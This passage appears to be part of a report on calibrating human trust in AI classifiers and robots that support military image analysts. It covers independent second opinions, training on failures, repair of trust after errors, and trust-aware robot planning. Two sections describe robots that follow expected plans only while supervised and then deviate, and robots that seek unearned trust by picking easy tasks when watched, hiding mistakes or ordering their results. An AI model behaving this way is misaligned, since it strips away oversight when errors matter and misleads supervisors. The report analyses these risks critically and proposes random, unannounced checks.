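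### Second opinions

Suppose a second analyst, also right 80% of the time, examines only the images where the classifier and the first analyst give different answers, and the team takes the majority answer. If all errors are independent, the team will be right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the classifier alone. The second analyst examines only about a quarter of the images.

If the second analyst sees the classifier's label and copies it half the time, accuracy falls to 91.4%, which halves the improvement. The second analyst should therefore not see the earlier answers, and should preferably see a different image of the same object. Another AI model would be faster than a second analyst, but the earlier measurements of language models suggest that it would probably share some of the classifier's mistakes.

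This arrangement never catches an error that the classifier and the first analyst both make. In the example, that happens on 2% of all images, or about 2.7% of the images on which they agree. The arrangement also gives the first analyst a reason to agree with the classifier, since every conflict creates work for a colleague. Sending a random sample of agreed images to the second analyst would help with both problems. The team could estimate how many errors it was missing, and the first analyst would know that an image might be reviewed even if they agreed with the classifier.

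### Training on real failures

An analyst who learns only from ordinary work may wait a long time to see a rare failure. If a classifier makes a certain mistake on 1% of images, the analyst must review about 230 images to have a 90% chance of seeing it once. A training course can present 20 such mistakes in an hour, including ones caused by mud on the lens, fog, or tractors that look like launchers.

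*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Walliser and colleagues on training people who supervise drones. In one experiment, about 160 people checked the targets that four simulated drones had identified. All four drones were always right for half of the participants, while one drone was right only 70% of the time for the rest. Only some participants received information about each drone's accuracy.

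Without accuracy information, people trusted and checked all the drones about equally, so they apparently did not identify the faulty one. With it, they trusted the faulty drone less and checked it more. But they also checked the three perfect drones more than people whose drones were all perfect, which is the system-wide trust effect described earlier. In a test of possible remedies, combining accuracy information with training in realistic scenarios produced the best checking rates and response times.

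Training analysts on a classifier's failures could easily cause under-trust. If half of the images in the course show mistakes, an analyst may come to expect that rate at work, so the course should also teach how common each kind of mistake is. It will need updating whenever the classifier changes, because a new version may fix the old mistakes and make others.

### Repairing trust after a robot's error

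A robot that has made a mistake can apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or deny responsibility. A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information, found that these strategies had a small effect on trust overall, and that apologies and explanations worked best.

How well an explanation restores trust also depends on the reason for the failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard and then explained why. When the partner said that it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation restored trust in its ability, goodwill and integrity. When it said that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk, the explanation restored trust only in its ability. Participants responded the same way to human and robot partners.

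Promises are risky because the robot may fail again. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, found that a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denials made people more uncomfortable than an apology or an offer of compensation, and that people who were generally more trusting responded better to apologies.

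These experiments measure whether trust recovers, but recovery is desirable only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. An apology provides no evidence about whether the robot will classify the next image correctly, but an explanation can if it is true and someone can check it. For example, if the robot reports mud on its lens, the analyst has good reason to discount the earlier mistake once a technician has cleaned the lens, but has reason to expect more mistakes until then.

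Renewed good performance is better evidence, but it restores trust more slowly. The analyst in the Beta model example starts with mean trust of 0.80. If failures and successes have equal weight, four correct labels make up for one wrong label. If failures weigh three times as much, it takes 12.

Little is known about how long an apology or explanation keeps working. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky decisions, only one of which deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, people's reliance fell less than their reported trust. Fike and colleagues call for studies that follow people over repeated interactions. Until researchers run them, a commander should not assume that an analyst who accepts a robot's apology will still trust it days later, or that an analyst who reports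 less trust will check its work more.

### Robots that plan around the operator's trust

Some robots estimate how much a person trusts them and choose their actions accordingly. Warmsley and colleagues describe one that Chen and colleagues built in 2018 to clear a table with a person. The robot could not observe trust directly, so it inferred a trust level and chose the actions predicted to give the best long-term team performance. It learned to pick up low-risk objects while trust was low and high-risk ones once trust was high. For example, a person is more likely to let the robot handle a fragile glass after watching it handle plastic bottles safely.

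Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, studied a robot whose supervisor has an inaccurate idea of the task. For example, the supervisor might not know that a shorter route is open. The robot can take the longer route the supervisor expects, or it can take the shorter one, which looks like a mistake to the supervisor, who may stop the robot if they are watching.

The robot's planning model has several levels of trust, and the supervisor watches less often at higher levels. Trust rises by one level each time the robot does what the supervisor expects. It also rises if the robot takes an unexpected route while the supervisor isn't watching, because the supervisor learns only that the robot finished the task. If the supervisor sees the unexpected route, trust may stay the same or fall. The robot then calculates which choice at each level leads to the lowest total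 cost over time.

In a simulated Mars mission with four levels of trust, the best policy was to follow the plan the supervisor expected at the three lowest levels and the lower-cost plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for always doing what the supervisor expected.

The researchers also tested the approach with 79 people, most of them university students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed while they weren't watching. The trust-aware robot followed the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the more efficient plan at the two higher ones. By the last round, average trust in this robot was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between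 the plans at random and 0.39 for one that always took the more efficient plan.

A robot that always did what people expected gained trust faster than the trust-aware one, but its average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was much higher (3,170 compared with 156). Its costs also varied enormously, and the researchers had assigned very high costs to some obstacles, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of how much a real team would gain from the trust-aware robot.

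### The danger of unearned trust

A robot rewarded for being trusted may seek trust it has not earned. It could choose easy tasks when someone is watching, hide mistakes or present its best results last. This would raise its trust score or its supervisor's confidence without making it more reliable. Even a robot rewarded only for efficiency has a reason to seek unearned trust if supervision slows it down.

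The Mars rover's policy has the same structure. The robot behaves as expected until its supervisor stops watching closely, then does something the supervisor would probably have stopped. This is harmless in the example because the robot understands the task and the supervisor does not. If the robot is the one that misunderstands the task, the policy removes supervision just when the team needs it.

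Easy tasks can also raise trust too high when the robot isn't deceiving anyone. Suppose a robot is right on 99% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones, and it chooses 20 clear images while trust is low. If it gets them all right, an analyst whose trust started at 0.80 will now trust it at 0.93, which is 23 points too high for foggy images. The analyst could avoid this mistake by keeping separate records for clear and foggy images, as described earlier, but would have no record for foggy images because the robot chose only clear ones.

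*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the order of a classifier's results affects trust. In the study, 364 people viewed 14 images from a simulated classifier, in either a military or a social media setting. Most participants saw one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that designers could manipulate trust by arranging for a sequence to end well, and that this could also happen by accident.

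Designers can reward the robot for the team's results instead of for trust. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot was designed to improve team performance, and Zahedi and colleagues' robot to minimise total cost. Trust then matters only as a means to those goals. This removes the direct incentive to gain trust, but not the incentive to avoid costly supervision.

Zahedi and colleagues also reply that if the robot may be wrong about the task, designers can account for the chance that it will fail while nobody is watching and attach a large penalty to that outcome. The robot would then sometimes choose to stay under supervision.

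Whether this works depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own error rate. Suppose watching a task takes 10 points off the score and prevents every failure, while an unwatched failure takes off 500. A robot that estimates its failure rate at 1% will calculate an expected loss of 5 points per unwatched task, so it will try to reduce supervision. If it actually fails 5% of the time, the expected loss is 25 points, and someone should watch every task. An overconfident robot will therefore seek too much trust even with the penalty in place.

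It is safer for the command centre, rather than the robot, to choose which tasks are checked. If the centre picks them at random and does not tell the robot which ones, the robot cannot do its best work only on the tasks that will be inspected. The robot can still use estimated trust to decide when to explain itself or ask for help, which carries less risk than using it to decide when to behave as expected.

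### Time, workload and trained operators

Most remedies take time. In Ingram and colleagues' experiment, people spent 19.2 seconds per image with the bar chart and 16.4 seconds without confidence information, although they did not rate the work as more demanding. The same delay would add about 19 minutes to a batch of 400 images, a lot for an analyst who has one hour. Ma and colleagues' participants found the system more complex when it displayed both chances or sometimes made them answer first.

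Software can reduce the burden on people by stepping in only when they seem to trust a system too much or too little. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* proposes detecting this from people's behaviour. Warmsley and colleagues describe a related method by Fukuchi and Yamada, which shows the AI's confidence only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. This method needed fewer messages and still avoided over-reliance and under-reliance. Good requests for help can also save work, and in one case they cut unnecessary takeovers from 9.4 to 4.1 per session.

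There is little evidence on trained operators. Ahn, Behzad, Ma and their colleagues all recruited members of the public online. Warmsley and colleagues' 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the company that developed the system. Their experience with AI may have helped them understand more quickly what the system's confidence meant.

The earlier experiments with West Point cadets and dermatologists do not show whether information about reliability improves calibration, because in both the researchers changed how they described the adviser but not how accurate it was.

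An armed force could test a remedy during ordinary shifts by planting images with known answers and giving only some analysts the new display. It would need about 290 wrong labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong labels that analysts accept. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would produce that many in about 2,900 images. The test would also have to count the correct labels that analysts rejected, since a display that made them reject every label would also stop them accepting wrong ones.
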